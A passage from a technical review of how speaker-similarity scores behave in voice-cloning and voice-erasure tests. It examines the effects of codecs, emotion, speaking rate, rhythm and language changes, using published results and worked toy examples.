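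They argue that developers train neural codecs to sound good, so the extra bits go to details that listeners notice and not to the small differences a verifier uses. They also suggest that a codec may assign similar sounds from different speakers to the same codebook entry. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either. DAC at 8 kbps did about as well as EnCodec at 24 kbps, which suggests that a codec's design matters as much as its bitrate.

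The experimenters appear to have compressed both recordings in every pair. A trace that the codec leaves equally on all speech would then raise the scores of all pairs together and have little effect on the EER, so the tenfold rise at 1.5 kbps must have another cause. An erasure test usually compares synthetic speech with an uncompressed recording. The trace is then in only one of the two, which lowers the score further, and these figures don't include that drop.

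### Seven codecs on African speech

*How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested seven neural codecs at various settings on speech unlike most of what their developers had used. One collection contains African names and short phrases, another conversations in African-accented English, and the third speech in Nigerian languages. The main speaker verifier was ECAPA-TDNN.

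Of the codecs tested, DAC did best on all three collections, with EERs below 1% on the names and 0% on the other two. EnCodec's EERs were between 0.3% and 3.2%. Codecs with very low token rates did much worse. On the conversations, the EER was 10.6% for FocalCodec at its lowest setting and 16.1% for the smallest version of WavTokenizer.

These figures probably come from an easier task than recognising a speaker. The number of trials is the square of the number of files (about 2,400 trials for 49 files, and 10,000 for 100), and many of the EERs are exact multiples of one divided by the number of files. That pattern would arise if each file had only one correct match, its own compressed copy. The original and the copy would share the same words, room and microphone as well as the same speaker. An EER of 0% would then mean that every copy was closer to its own original than to other people's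 recordings, but it would not show that the codec had preserved the voice perfectly.

Okocha and Grant then scored the conversations again with MFCC-GMM, an older kind of verifier that models short-term spectra with a mixture of bell curves. This changed the ranking, so the choice of codec for preserving identity would have depended on the verifier. WavTokenizer's figure fell from 16.1% to 2.4%, while the figures for FocalCodec's settings rose from 4–11% to 14–27%.

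Okocha and Grant conclude that the older verifier is too weak for the job and that a strong neural one is necessary. Thakur and colleagues' results partly support this, because their three modern verifiers all agreed on when EnCodec was better than Opus. But Okocha and Grant had no listeners to settle the disagreement, and Chen and colleagues found that a verifier's accuracy is almost no guide to how well it agrees with human listeners. Comparing two strong encoders of different designs would have been more informative.

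Automatic estimates of naturalness do not show these losses. On two of the three collections, FocalCodec's lowest setting ranked first by one such estimate, UTMOS, and 31st by EER. In an erasure test, speech could therefore score very well for naturalness even though the codec has lowered its similarity score.

### SIM-o and SIM-r

SIM-r, which compares generated speech with a resynthesised prompt, goes back to VALL-E. Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E's output with the prompt after passing the prompt through EnCodec. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) named this score SIM-r and recommended SIM-o, which uses the original prompt, because each system resynthesises the prompt with its own codec or vocoder, so SIM-r values from different systems don't have a common reference.

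The toy encoder from the first section shows how the two scores differ. Anna's original prompt is (3, 4, 0), and the codec adds 2 to the third number of everything it processes. Her resynthesised prompt is therefore (3, 4, 2), and a slightly inaccurate clone might be (4, 3, 2). The clone's SIM-o is 24 / (5 × √29) = 0.89 and its SIM-r is 28 / 29 = 0.97. If the clone has Beth's voice instead, (7, 1, 2), its SIM-o is 0.68 and its SIM-r is 0.73. SIM-r is higher both times because the codec leaves the same trace in the output and the resynthesised prompt, which makes them more similar whoever is speaking.

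Le and colleagues report both scores for several systems. *SD-Eval* (2024) gives a further pair, for CLaM-TTS.

| System and task | SIM-o | SIM-r | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E, continuing a recording | 0.452 | 0.508 | 0.056 |
| VoiceBox, continuing a recording | 0.593 | 0.616 | 0.023 |
| VoiceBox, new sentence | 0.662 | 0.681 | 0.019 |
| CLaM-TTS, new sentence | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| A3T, new sentence | 0.046 | 0.146 | 0.100 |

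Real recordings scored 0.754 in the VALL-E test, 0.302 above VALL-E's SIM-o. Resynthesising the prompt raises VALL-E's score by 0.056, less than a fifth of that gap. This suggests that most of the gap has causes other than codec traces, such as imperfect copying of the voice. The split is rough because cosine similarities aren't strictly additive, and because any speaker detail that the codec removes is missing from both of the clips that SIM-r compares.

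A3T, an older speech-editing system, has the largest gap and got 63% of the words wrong. Its SIM-r of 0.146 is slightly above the average of 0.09 that Kim and colleagues found for strangers, and its SIM-o is below that average. A shared vocoder can evidently add 0.1 to the score of speech that hardly resembles the target.

The gap for VoiceBox is about 0.02, while Kim and colleagues found a distance of 0.57 between the same-speaker ceiling and the different-speaker floor. So ordinary vocoder traces are far too small to explain a fall from the ceiling to the floor.

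Other choices in the test can matter more than the codec. *Position* (2025) describes two ways of computing SIM-o when a system continues a recording. One compares the three-second prompt with the new speech only, and the other leaves the prompt attached to the output. On the same test set, the first gave 0.754 and the second 0.905, a difference nearly three times VALL-E's gap.

### When the codec really has removed the voice

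SIM-o and SIM-r both involve a clone, so neither isolates the effect of the codec. It is more direct to resynthesise a real recording with the codec and compare the copy with the original. Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) did this with nine codecs in *CodecMOS-Accent* and had 25 listeners rate the same copies. Listeners judged on a five-point scale whether the copy and the original had the same speaker, and separately how natural the copy sounded. The table shows the uncompressed recordings and six of the codecs.

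| Codec | ECAPA-TDNN score | Same speaker, out of 5 | Naturalness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.76 | 4.05 |
| NanoCodec | 0.87 | 4.56 | 4.07 |
| NeuCodec | 0.77 | 4.12 | 4.05 |
| SNAC | 0.70 | 4.27 | 3.37 |
| DAC, 6 kbps | 0.61 | 3.33 | 1.42 |
| WavTokenizer, 40 Hz | 0.58 | 3.90 | 3.20 |
| SpeechTokenizer, 2 layers | 0.31 | 2.84 | 1.39 |

The drop in SNAC's similarity score looks like a false alarm. Its copies lost 0.30 in similarity to their originals, about as much as Kunešová and colleagues found between two recordings of one person on the same type of encoder. But listeners rated the copies 4.27, half a point below the untouched recordings and higher than NeuCodec's copies, which had a better similarity score.

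Older evidence also suggests that listeners can recognise voices after heavy compression. In *Speaker Identification in Low-Rate Coded Speech*, Catellier and Voran taught 25 listeners six unfamiliar voices, then played them clips of about one to two seconds. Most clips had passed through codecs at 1.2 to 4.4 kbps, some with added transmission errors. The listeners named the right speaker 66% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Catellier and Voran estimated that identifying the speaker was about three times more robust to the degradation than understanding the words.

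By contrast, SpeechTokenizer with only two of its layers had both the lowest score from the encoder and the lowest speaker rating from listeners. For comparison, Wang and colleagues included GSLM, a system that re-creates speech from tokens that mainly encode what someone said and discard identity almost completely. Its output scored 0.126 against the original speaker, close to the level of strangers, although only 12.4% of the words were wrong. This score was low because the voice had been lost, so it should not be treated as a codec artifact.

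Across the 24 codecs and voice cloners in the study by Huang and colleagues, the encoder's average scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the listeners' averages. For individual recordings, the correlation was only 0.39. The score is therefore reasonable evidence that one codec preserves voices better than another, but weak evidence about a particular clip.

Unlike a real loss, a shared trace leaves the differences between speakers intact. In the toy encoder, the codec's 2 is as easy to subtract as the bad microphone's 5. But if a coarse codebook replaces both (3, 4) and (7, 1) with (5, 3), no later processing can tell the two women apart. Compressing recordings of many people and checking whether same-speaker pairs still score above different-speaker pairs would help to distinguish the two cases. By that test, EnCodec does little damage at 24 kbps, but at 1.5 kbps these encoders can no longer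 detect much of the difference between speakers.

A classifier trained on a codec's own output can find speaker information that an ordinary speaker encoder misses. *21Codec* (2026) describes a codec that stores the voice in a separate vector and tries to keep it out of the tokens. A classifier trained on those tokens still picked the right person out of 41,481 in 5.14% of cases, compared with 7.36% without the method. Random guessing would be right in 0.002% of cases, so the tokens still contained a good deal of information about the speaker. If the classifier had failed, the result would have been harder to interpret, because a stronger classifier might have succeeded.

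*Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* (2026) runs existing predictors of sex, age, accent and voice quality on speech decoded with one codebook, then with two, and so on, without training a new classifier for each codec. If the predicted traits remain stable while the similarity score falls, the speaker encoder is probably reacting to the codec. Two people can share all of these traits, though, so stable predictions don't prove that the individual is still recognisable.

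A codec built into a synthesizer leaves its usual decoding artifacts in speech generated both before and after the erasure. If the same system scores 0.6 before the erasure and 0.2 after it, against the same uncompressed prompt, those artifacts can't explain the drop. The codec could contribute only if the erasure changed how it behaves, for example by making the synthesizer choose combinations of tokens that the decoder turns into distorted sound.

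## Emotional speech, speaking style and speaking rate

People change their voices when they shout, whisper, hurry or lose their temper, and this can lower the similarity score even when noise, filters or codecs haven't altered the recording. One published erasure test seems to include a very large effect from such a change of voice.

### A clone that scored like a stranger

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, tested TruS on F5-TTS, an open-source voice-cloning synthesizer. TruS suppresses speaker-specific activity inside the synthesizer's network while it generates speech, without changing the weights. They tested it on ten speakers from LibriSpeech and ten from CREMA-D, a set of short recordings of 91 actors saying the same twelve sentences with different emotions.

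| | LibriSpeech | CREMA-D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS, no erasure | 0.668 | 0.217 | 0.451 |
| F5-TTS with TruS | 0.488 | 0.131 | 0.357 |
| Drop due to TruS | 0.180 | 0.086 | |

Moving from audiobooks to acted emotional speech lowered the score by 0.451 without any erasure, two and a half times the 0.180 reduction that TruS achieved on LibriSpeech.

Lee and colleagues cite ECAPA-TDNN as their encoder. Kunešová and colleagues used the same type of encoder and found an average similarity of 0.19 between recordings of different people, though in Czech. The ordinary clones of the CREMA-D actors therefore probably scored about as low as recordings of different people before TruS was applied, so the further fall to 0.131 is weak evidence that TruS removed the actors' voices.

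Emotion may not explain the 0.451, because CREMA-D also has shorter recordings than LibriSpeech and different speakers, microphones and rooms. F5-TTS may also have failed to clone these voices. A high word error rate would be a sign of that, but Lee and colleagues give word error rates for LibriSpeech (2.03% without TruS and 3.26% with it) and not for CREMA-D. For CREMA-D they used a network trained on emotional speech to score how closely the emotion of the output matched that of the reference, and the score was 0.732 without TruS and 0.723 with it. The clones may therefore have picked up something from their prompts, but it is hard to know how much without a score for unrelated recordings.

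Scoring pairs of genuine recordings of the same CREMA-D actor would show why the clones scored low. If genuine pairs average about 0.25 on this encoder, the clones were nearly as good as they could be, and the low score comes from the material. If genuine pairs average 0.6, F5-TTS failed to copy the actors. Lee and colleagues don't report this score, and the closest substitute is an older set of error rates.

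### Emotional speech from real people

Pappagari, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *x-vectors meet emotions*, compared real recordings from CREMA-D, MSP-Podcast (natural speech from podcasts) and IEMOCAP (conversations between actors). Within each collection, they used an encoder trained on 12,872 speakers to score every recording against every other recording by a speaker of the same sex. They then sorted the pairs by emotion (angry, happy, sad or neutral). The table shows averages of their EERs, in per cent, where lower is better.

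| Collection | Both neutral | Same emotion | Different emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | 9.0 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| CREMA-D | 26.9 | 24.1 | 31.8 |
| IEMOCAP | 39.4 | 40.9 | 43.6 |

Mismatched emotion raised the average EER in all three collections. The effect was largest on CREMA-D, where the mismatch added almost 8 percentage points, and the hardest combination, an angry recording against a sad one, had an EER of 34.7%.

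The choice of collection mattered much more than emotion. Neutral pairs from CREMA-D had three times the EER of neutral pairs from MSP-Podcast. Within CREMA-D, neutral pairs were slightly harder than pairs of angry, happy or sad recordings. This encoder evidently made many errors on the actors even when they spoke calmly, so emotion is probably not the main reason for the fall of 0.451.

Pappagari and colleagues attribute the high error rates on the other two collections to short recordings. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the CREMA-D recordings are shorter than those of IEMOCAP and still gave lower EERs. Pappagari and colleagues suggest that CREMA-D was easier because it has only twelve sentences.

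The bell-curve formula used earlier for noise gives a rough estimate of the CREMA-D ceiling. An EER of 26.9% puts the average same-speaker and different-speaker scores about 1.2 standard deviations apart. On LibriSpeech, the quartiles that Kim and colleagues found imply a gap of 4 to 5 standard deviations, with one standard deviation equal to about 0.13. If CREMA-D scores have the same spread, same-speaker pairs would average only about 0.15 higher than different-speaker pairs, and a clone scoring 0.217 might be close to the ceiling.

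This estimate combines the spread from one encoder with the error rate from another. ECAPA-TDNN may well separate these actors better than the older encoder did, which would put the scores of genuine pairs further above those of the clones. So F5-TTS may still have partly failed to clone their voices.

### Which changes of voice an encoder picks up

The feature-prediction experiment by Carbonneau and colleagues suggests which changes of style should matter. They added 1,172 speakers from LibriSpeech to the 42 in their other tests. For each feature, they fitted a lasso regression, which predicts the feature as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries and sets the weights of unhelpful entries to zero. They measured success by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the true values.

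In Carbonneau and colleagues' tests, the embeddings predicted average pitch and voice quality well, but timing and variation poorly. The three measures of voice quality were the strength of regular vibration relative to breath noise, small changes in loudness from one vibration to the next, and the balance of energy below and above 1,000 Hz. A random forest, which can find relationships that a weighted sum would miss, did about as well as a weighted sum, so the missing information about rhythm was probably not just hidden in a more complicated form. X-vector, an older and less accurate verifier, carried more information about rhythm than the newer encoders did.

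All the recordings were of people reading aloud in a neutral tone. People vary their speed and pitch much more in real life, so the experiment may understate how much extreme changes affect an embedding.

Still, the result suggests that anger and fear should move the embedding, because they tend to raise a person's average pitch and make the voice more strained. Whispering should move it further, because the vocal folds stop vibrating, which removes the pitch and leaves mostly breath noise. Speaking rate should have little effect of its own, but faster speech makes a recording shorter, and Carbonneau and colleagues had already found that a difference in length lowers the EER between two sets of one person's recordings.

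### Anger, shouting and whispering

The benchmark of Kamel and colleagues includes acted emotional speech from the RAVDESS collection, and shouted and whispered speech from the EARS collection, which was recorded in a room without echoes. The table gives EERs in per cent, averaged over twelve encoders. In the last column, one recording in each pair is neutral (for RAVDESS) or in a normal voice (for EARS).

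| Collection and style | Both recordings in this style | Neutral or normal against this style |
|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS, neutral | 8.3 | |
| RAVDESS, calm | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| RAVDESS, happy | 15.1 | 21.0 |
| RAVDESS, angry | 19.9 | 23.8 |
| RAVDESS, fearful | 19.1 | 25.6 |
| EARS, normal voice | 14.8 | |
| EARS, shouted | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| EARS, whispered | 15.7 | 20.9 |

Comparing a neutral recording with a fearful one gave three times the EER of comparing two neutral recordings. More than half of that increase also appeared when both recordings were fearful, so matching the emotion of the prompt and the output would remove only part of it. Fear may make one person's recordings vary more, or make different people's recordings more alike.

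Whispering made speakers harder to match than shouting did, as predicted. Two whispered recordings of one person were nearly as easy to match as two normal ones, so whispers still carry a good deal of information about who is speaking. The difficulty came mainly from comparing a whisper with a normal voice. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) also found this the hardest combination it tested. In its tests, ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 0.41% when both recordings were in a normal voice. The paper's proposed correction for whispered speech made results on normal speech slightly worse.

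The effect on a good speaker encoder is probably smaller than the averages in the table suggest. Five of the twelve encoders were not trained to tell speakers apart, and the results varied widely between encoders, with standard deviations of 11 to 20 percentage points.

The combined test of emotion and noise gives a better idea of what the seven speaker-trained encoders can do. For each setting, Kamel and colleagues predicted the joint error by the formula

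predicted EER = EER(emotion) + EER(noise) − EER(neutral, clean)

For the seven speaker-trained encoders, this prediction was zero or negative in 243 of 441 settings. Since an error rate can't be negative, that is possible only if the emotional recordings gave no more errors than the neutral ones. Emotion by itself therefore didn't increase these encoders' error rates in more than half of the settings.

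This is another reason to doubt that emotion alone lowered the CREMA-D clones' similarity score to 0.217. But similarity scores could fall a long way without adding any errors. If same-speaker pairs drop from 0.7 to 0.4 and different-speaker pairs stay near 0.1, a threshold of 0.25 separates them perfectly before and after. An erasure test that reports average scores would show the drop of 0.3, but the EER would stay at zero.

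### Fast and slow speech

To test whether speaking rate matters apart from length, an experimenter has to change the speed without changing the voice. Playing a recording faster changes both, because it raises all the frequencies. At 1.25 times the speed, a voice at 120 Hz rises to 150 Hz, and a resonance of the mouth at 500 Hz rises to 625 Hz. Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Representation Decomposition for Rate-Invariant Speaker Verification* that the result sounds like somebody else. They mention earlier work that used such copies as additional speakers when training an encoder.

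Tong and colleagues therefore used time-scale modification, which changes a recording's duration but not its pitch. They enrolled 40 VoxCeleb speakers at normal speed and tested them at speeds from half to double that. The table gives some of the EERs, in per cent, for three versions of their encoder.

| Training | 0.5× | 0.8× | 1× | 1.2× | 1.5× | 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | 5.84 | 4.32 | 3.99 | 4.05 | 4.69 | 6.21 |
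| Plus stretched and compressed copies | 3.98 | 3.69 | 3.58 | 3.69 | 3.89 | 4.45 |
| Plus removal of rate information | 3.13 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.94 | 3.07 | 3.78 |

For the ordinary encoder, speaking 20% faster added only 0.06 percentage points to the EER, and doubling the speed added about 2.2. Tong and colleagues suggest that fast recordings do worse because they are shorter and contain less information. That is plausible, but they did not test it by cutting normal-speed recordings to half their length.

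Length can't explain why the EER rose by almost 2 points at half speed, because those recordings were twice as long. Tong and colleagues attribute the rise to distortion of the spectrum in slowed speech. Since the slowing was artificial, the distortion may come from the stretching software and may not occur when people speak slowly.

They also used real recordings of 42 people saying the Chinese wake-up phrase "Hi, Mia" at three speeds. An encoder trained on all three had an EER of 1.25% for slow speech, 1.13% for normal speech and 4.64% for fast speech. Slow speech barely raised the error, while fast speech roughly quadrupled it. This is consistent with an effect of shorter recordings, which should be especially strong for such a short phrase. But people also run sounds together when they speak fast, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

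Kamel and colleagues report very different figures. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, comparing pairs of recordings at normal speed gave an average EER of 10.8%. Speeding up one recording in each pair by a quarter, which made it only a fifth shorter, raised the EER to 33.7%. Speeding up both gave an EER of 19.2%, so most of the increase came from the mismatch in speed.

Kamel and colleagues' documentation describes the change as a time-scale perturbation, which should have kept the pitch. If the software resampled the audio instead, the pitch and resonances would have risen with the speed and the voice would have sounded like a different person, which would explain these numbers well. Poor stretching that left a strong artifact in one recording of each pair could also explain them. Kamel and colleagues admit that the code they released may not have produced all their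 results, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right. The experiment by Tong and colleagues is a better guide. In it, an ordinary change of pace barely affected a verifier.

Neither experiment varied pitch alone. The feature-prediction results suggest that pitch would have a larger effect than rate, but how much larger is still unknown.

### Is rhythm a nuisance or part of the voice?

So far, speaking rate has counted as a nuisance factor, which is how Tong and colleagues treat it. People speak faster when they are in a hurry and more slowly when they are tired or ill, but they are still the same people. The last row of the table supports this view, at least for verification. Training the encoder to separate rate information from identity lowered the EER even at normal speed, from 3.58% to 2.92%.

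Carbonneau and colleagues disagree, arguing that a person's natural rhythm is part of their identity, along with accent and habits of pronunciation, and that a score that ignores rhythm measures only part of how well a synthesizer has copied somebody. Speaker verification can work without rhythm because timbre and pitch are usually enough to tell two people apart, but an evaluation of a cloned voice has to check everything that makes the person recognisable.

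Whether rhythm can identify anyone is a factual question, and Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2024), in *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification*, tested it on 2,338 LibriSpeech readers. They threw away everything except how long each person's speech sounds lasted. If μᵢ(k) is the average duration of sound k for speaker i, and there are N sounds, one of their distances between speakers i and j is

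distance = 1 − (1/N) × Σₖ min(μᵢ(k)/μⱼ(k), μⱼ(k)/μᵢ(k))

Suppose Anna's "a" lasts 100 milliseconds on average and her "s" 120, while Beth's "a" lasts 120 and her "s" 100. For each sound, the ratio of the shorter duration to the longer is 0.83, so the distance is 0.17, although both women speak at the same rate, taking 220 milliseconds to say the two sounds.

With one utterance per speaker, this distance gave an EER of about 39% to 40%, not much better than guessing. With 60 utterances, the EER fell to 2.5% at the best setting. Speaking rate alone gave an EER of 38.6% with one utterance and 11.8% with 60. When Tomashenko and colleagues adjusted all utterances to the same overall rate and used a finer set of sounds, the EER with 60 utterances was as low as 2.0%. So most of the identifying information lies in how a person divides time between sounds, and measuring it takes many sentences.

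Some of this success may come from the books, because a reader's style, and so the timing, can depend on what they are reading. In another test, a synthesizer read the transcripts aloud in new voices with new timing, which should have removed the original rhythm. The EER on 60 utterances was still 26.3%, well below the 50% expected by chance.

### A distance for rhythm

Carbonneau and colleagues propose their own measure, U3D, short for Unit Duration Distribution Distance. It needs no transcripts and works in three steps.

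It begins by sorting speech into broad types of sound. HuBERT, a network trained on unlabelled speech, converts the audio into a sequence of small units. A clustering procedure then merges similar units into groups that roughly match categories such as vowels, nasals, stops and silence.

Next, the software cuts each recording into segments that stay within one group and measures how long each one lasts. This gives a distribution of durations per group for each speaker. Two people can have the same average pause but different distributions, for example if one makes pauses of similar length and the other mixes very short pauses with long ones.

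The last step is to measure how far apart the two speakers' distributions are, using the Wasserstein distance. For two lists of equal size, this means sorting both and averaging the differences between matching entries. If Anna's vowels last 80, 100 and 120 milliseconds and Beth's last 90, 110 and 160, the differences are 10, 10 and 40, and the distance is 20. U3D is the average of these distances over all the groups.

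The table gives the average results for the ARCTIC and L2-ARCTIC speakers. The last column leaves out silence and averages the other five groups.

| Comparison | U3D | Silence only | Without silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one speaker's recordings | 2.15 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Speaker with the closest syllable rate | 18.40 | 71.9 | 7.7 |
| Random other speaker | 21.53 | 71.4 | 11.6 |

Two people who speak at almost the same rate are more than eight times as far apart as two halves of one person's recordings. Pauses account for about two thirds of the 18.40. Some of that may come from how each recording was trimmed, since silence at the start or end of a file has little to do with the speaker. With silence removed, the ratio is still between five and six. More than half of the speakers are non-native and have a variety of accents, so accent may explain part of the remaining difference.

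These results show that rhythm differs between people, but they don't refute Tong and colleagues, because both halves of each speaker's recordings were neutral readings. Carbonneau and colleagues leave other kinds of speech to future work. The two sides disagree about how much one person's rhythm changes from day to day and mood to mood. If a calm and an angry recording of the same actor had a U3D of 15, a U3D of 18 between a clone and its target would mean very little. CREMA-D and RAVDESS would suit this comparison because their actors repeat the same sentences in each emotion.

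Whether rhythm is part of a speaker's identity affects what counts as complete erasure. Lee and colleagues designed TruS to suppress identity while preserving prosody and emotion, which makes sense if prosody is separate from identity. If rhythm is part of identity, TruS leaves some of that identity in the output by design, and a speaker encoder will hardly detect it. The remaining timing would be nearly useless for identifying anyone from a single cloned sentence. It might be enough over dozens of sentences, but only if F5-TTS copies a speaker's rhythm, which Lee and colleagues did not measure.

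## The same speaker in another language or accent

A person who switches language uses different speech sounds, a different rhythm and sometimes a different pitch. Some cloning systems can produce Spanish speech from an English voice prompt, so a test of voice erasure may compare recordings in two languages.

### Why a change of language moves the embedding

An embedding summarises the sounds in a recording, and languages differ in the sounds they use. Spanish has five vowels, while Portuguese also has nasal vowels and weakens its unstressed ones, so the resonances of a bilingual person's mouth are spread differently in each language. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Multilingual Speaker Recognition*, suspect that differences in prosody matter too, but did not test this separately.

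The training data adds to the problem because most speakers in it use few languages, so an encoder can learn to treat language as a feature of the person (Thienpondt, Desplanques and Demuynck, 2021, *Tackling the Score Shift in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification by Exploiting Language Information*). If Anna speaks only English in the training data and Beth only Spanish, detecting the language helps to tell them apart. Relying on language in this way later lowers the score between Anna's English and her Spanish.

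Suppose the third number in the toy encoder is 0 for English and 5 for Spanish. Anna's English (3, 4, 0) and her Spanish (3, 4, 5) score 0.71, but her Spanish and Beth's Spanish (7, 1, 5) score 0.82, so changing the language lowers the score more than changing the speaker. *TidyVoice* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in real encoders. The hardest distinction in its test was between one speaker in two languages and two speakers in one language.

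*Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages* (Buitrago and Hernando, 2026) measured the shift between languages in bilingual Common Voice volunteers by averaging each person's embeddings in Spanish and in the other language, then subtracting one average from the other.

| Language paired with Spanish | Speakers | Average length of shift | Agreement in direction |
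|---|---|---|---|
| Galician | 21 | 0.425 | 0.026 |
| Catalan | 300 | 0.516 | 0.258 |
| Basque | 64 | 0.538 | 0.248 |
| Portuguese | 40 | 0.785 | 0.421 |

The last column gives the average cosine between two people's shifts, which would be 1 if everyone's embedding moved in the same direction. Galician, whose sounds are closest to those of Spanish, gave the smallest shift, and Portuguese gave the largest.

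If each shift has a shared part and an unrelated personal part, the average cosine between speakers' shifts is roughly the shared fraction of the squared length. Subtracting the average Portuguese shift from everyone would then shorten a typical shift from 0.785 to 0.785 × √0.58, or about 0.60. So a single correction for language, similar to device centring, would leave most of the shift.

These lengths probably overstate the effect on a good encoder, because Buitrago and Hernando chose an encoder they already knew was sensitive to language. Part of each shift is also ordinary variation between sets of recordings, and they give no figure for two sets in the same language that would show how much. The Galician shift may be mostly this variation, because it has almost no common direction.

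### Ten bilingual speakers

*Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares scores within and across languages for ten women who had spoken Cantonese and English since childhood. Each woman said two greetings in each language, in recordings of 1.2 to 1.9 seconds. The researchers scored 220 pairs of recordings with 18 existing encoders and with copies of those encoders given some extra training on Cantonese.

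| Languages in the pair | Same speaker | Different speakers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Cantonese only | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| One of each | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Xu and colleagues report the differences. The other two columns can be calculated from their averages for each language condition, because 10 of every 55 pairs had the same speaker.

Mixing languages lowered the same-speaker score by 0.07 compared with English pairs, a third of the distance between the English ceiling and floor. In this material, the mixed pairs still scored far above pairs of different speakers.

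The drop of 0.07 may correspond to a drop of 0.14 in cosine, the scale that most erasure tests use. Xu and colleagues used a toolkit called WeSpeaker, whose standard similarity function appears to convert cosines from the range −1 to 1 into the range 0 to 1, which would halve any difference. The conversion would also explain why even the lowest scores were high.

In an earlier study, forty listeners rated the same pairs and also heard less similarity when the languages differed, especially when both recordings were of one speaker. So part of the fall in the encoder's score reflects a difference that people notice. But the sample was small, with ten young women saying four phrases, and such short recordings would make the scores unstable in any language.

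The extra training on about nine hours of Cantonese speech from 20 people did not help. It slightly lowered the scores for both same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. Xu and colleagues argue that a shortage of data would have produced no change rather than a reversal. This argument is not very convincing, because retraining a large encoder on 20 people can easily damage what it learned from thousands.

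### How much does multilingual training help?

Nam and colleagues built a test, VoxCeleb1-B, in which every same-speaker pair crosses languages and every different-speaker pair shares a language. The better of their two encoders had an EER of 1.17% on the standard VoxCeleb test and 5.96% on this one. They then trained that encoder alongside a second network that predicted the language from the embedding, and penalised the encoder when the prediction was correct. This lowered the EER on VoxCeleb1-B to 3.69%, closing a little under half of the gap. A classifier could still identify the language for 80% of the embeddings, down from 88%.

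Farhadipour and colleagues took the simpler approach of training on more people. They fine-tuned an encoder on 141,623 speakers of 81 languages, each recorded in only one language. The EER fell from 3.89% to 1.65% on multilingual speakers and from 2.74% to 0.35% on speakers who each used a single language, so the difference between the two tests went from 1.15 to 1.30 percentage points. The encoder became better at recognising people in this kind of recording, but there is little sign that the extra difficulty of changing language shrank. The two tests have different speakers, so the comparison is rough.

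Fine-tuning on 3,666 people who did speak several languages lowered the equal error rate (EER) on multilingual speakers, but only to 3.72%. It also raised the EER on the standard VoxCeleb test from 0.30% to 4.00%. Farhadipour and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of speakers. If 3,666 people were too few, 20 Cantonese speakers probably were too.

The multilingual test may also miss the largest shifts. Several people sometimes share one Common Voice account. To exclude such accounts, Farhadipour and colleagues removed 433 of 4,907 multilingual accounts in which many cross-language pairs scored below 0.2. Most of these were probably shared, but the filter would also have removed a bilingual speaker whose embedding moved a long way between languages. Buitrago and Hernando describe no such filter, so some of the shifts they report may be differences between people.

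Thienpondt and colleagues corrected the scores as well as the encoder. Leaving out a term for recording length, their calibration has the form

calibrated score = w₁ × SIM + w₂ × (language difference) + b

where the weights come from pairs with known answers, and a separate network measures how different the two languages are. On their validation data, training with each speaker in two languages lowered the EER from 2.41% to 2.25%. Correcting for length lowered it to 2.11%, and correcting for language lowered it to 1.63%. On the final test data, the whole set of changes only moved the EER from 2.78% to 2.72%, which Thienpondt and colleagues attribute to shorter recordings.

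The different-speaker floor also depends on language. *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials* (2025) reports that two different people get higher similarity scores when their languages are more alike, if the encoder was not trained on those languages. The effect was stronger in an encoder with multilingual training. A floor measured on pairs of English speakers may therefore be wrong for pairs in which one person speaks English and the other Spanish.

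*Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes an entry to a competition on this problem. The developers cloned their training speakers' voices into ten languages, producing 349,500 artificial sentences. An encoder trained this way might suit tests of cloning across languages, but it also learns to accept the cloning system's errors as genuine.

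### The Voice Conversion Challenge 2020

Voice conversion changes the speaker of a recording but keeps the words. *Voice Conversion Challenge 2020* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which listeners judged and encoders scored the same converted speech, within English and across languages.

In the first task, 31 teams converted English sentences into the voices of other English speakers. In the second, 28 teams converted English sentences into the voices of six people, with about five minutes of speech from each, all in Finnish, German or Mandarin. These six also spoke English, so the organisers had genuine English recordings for comparison. Listeners heard a converted sentence and a genuine recording, which was in English or the target's other language, and rated on a four-point scale whether the speaker was the same. They were told to ignore the language.

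In the first task, eight systems had similarity scores that were not significantly different from those of genuine recordings of the targets, and listeners accepted more than 90% of the systems' sentences as the target speaker. Similarity was lower in the second task, and lowest for the Mandarin speakers.

Das, Kinnunen and colleagues (2020), in *Predictions of Subjective Ratings and Spoofing Assessments*, scored the entries with an x-vector encoder and compared each system's average score with its average listener rating. As with clones, a high EER means a close match. The table gives the correlations.

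| Measure and listeners | Within English | Across languages |
|---|---|---|
| EER, English listeners | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Cosine similarity, English listeners | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| EER, Japanese listeners | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Cosine similarity, Japanese listeners | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The encoder ranked systems nearly as well across languages as within English. The correlation between cosine similarity and English listeners' judgements was 0.84 for German targets, 0.74 for Mandarin and 0.70 for Finnish.

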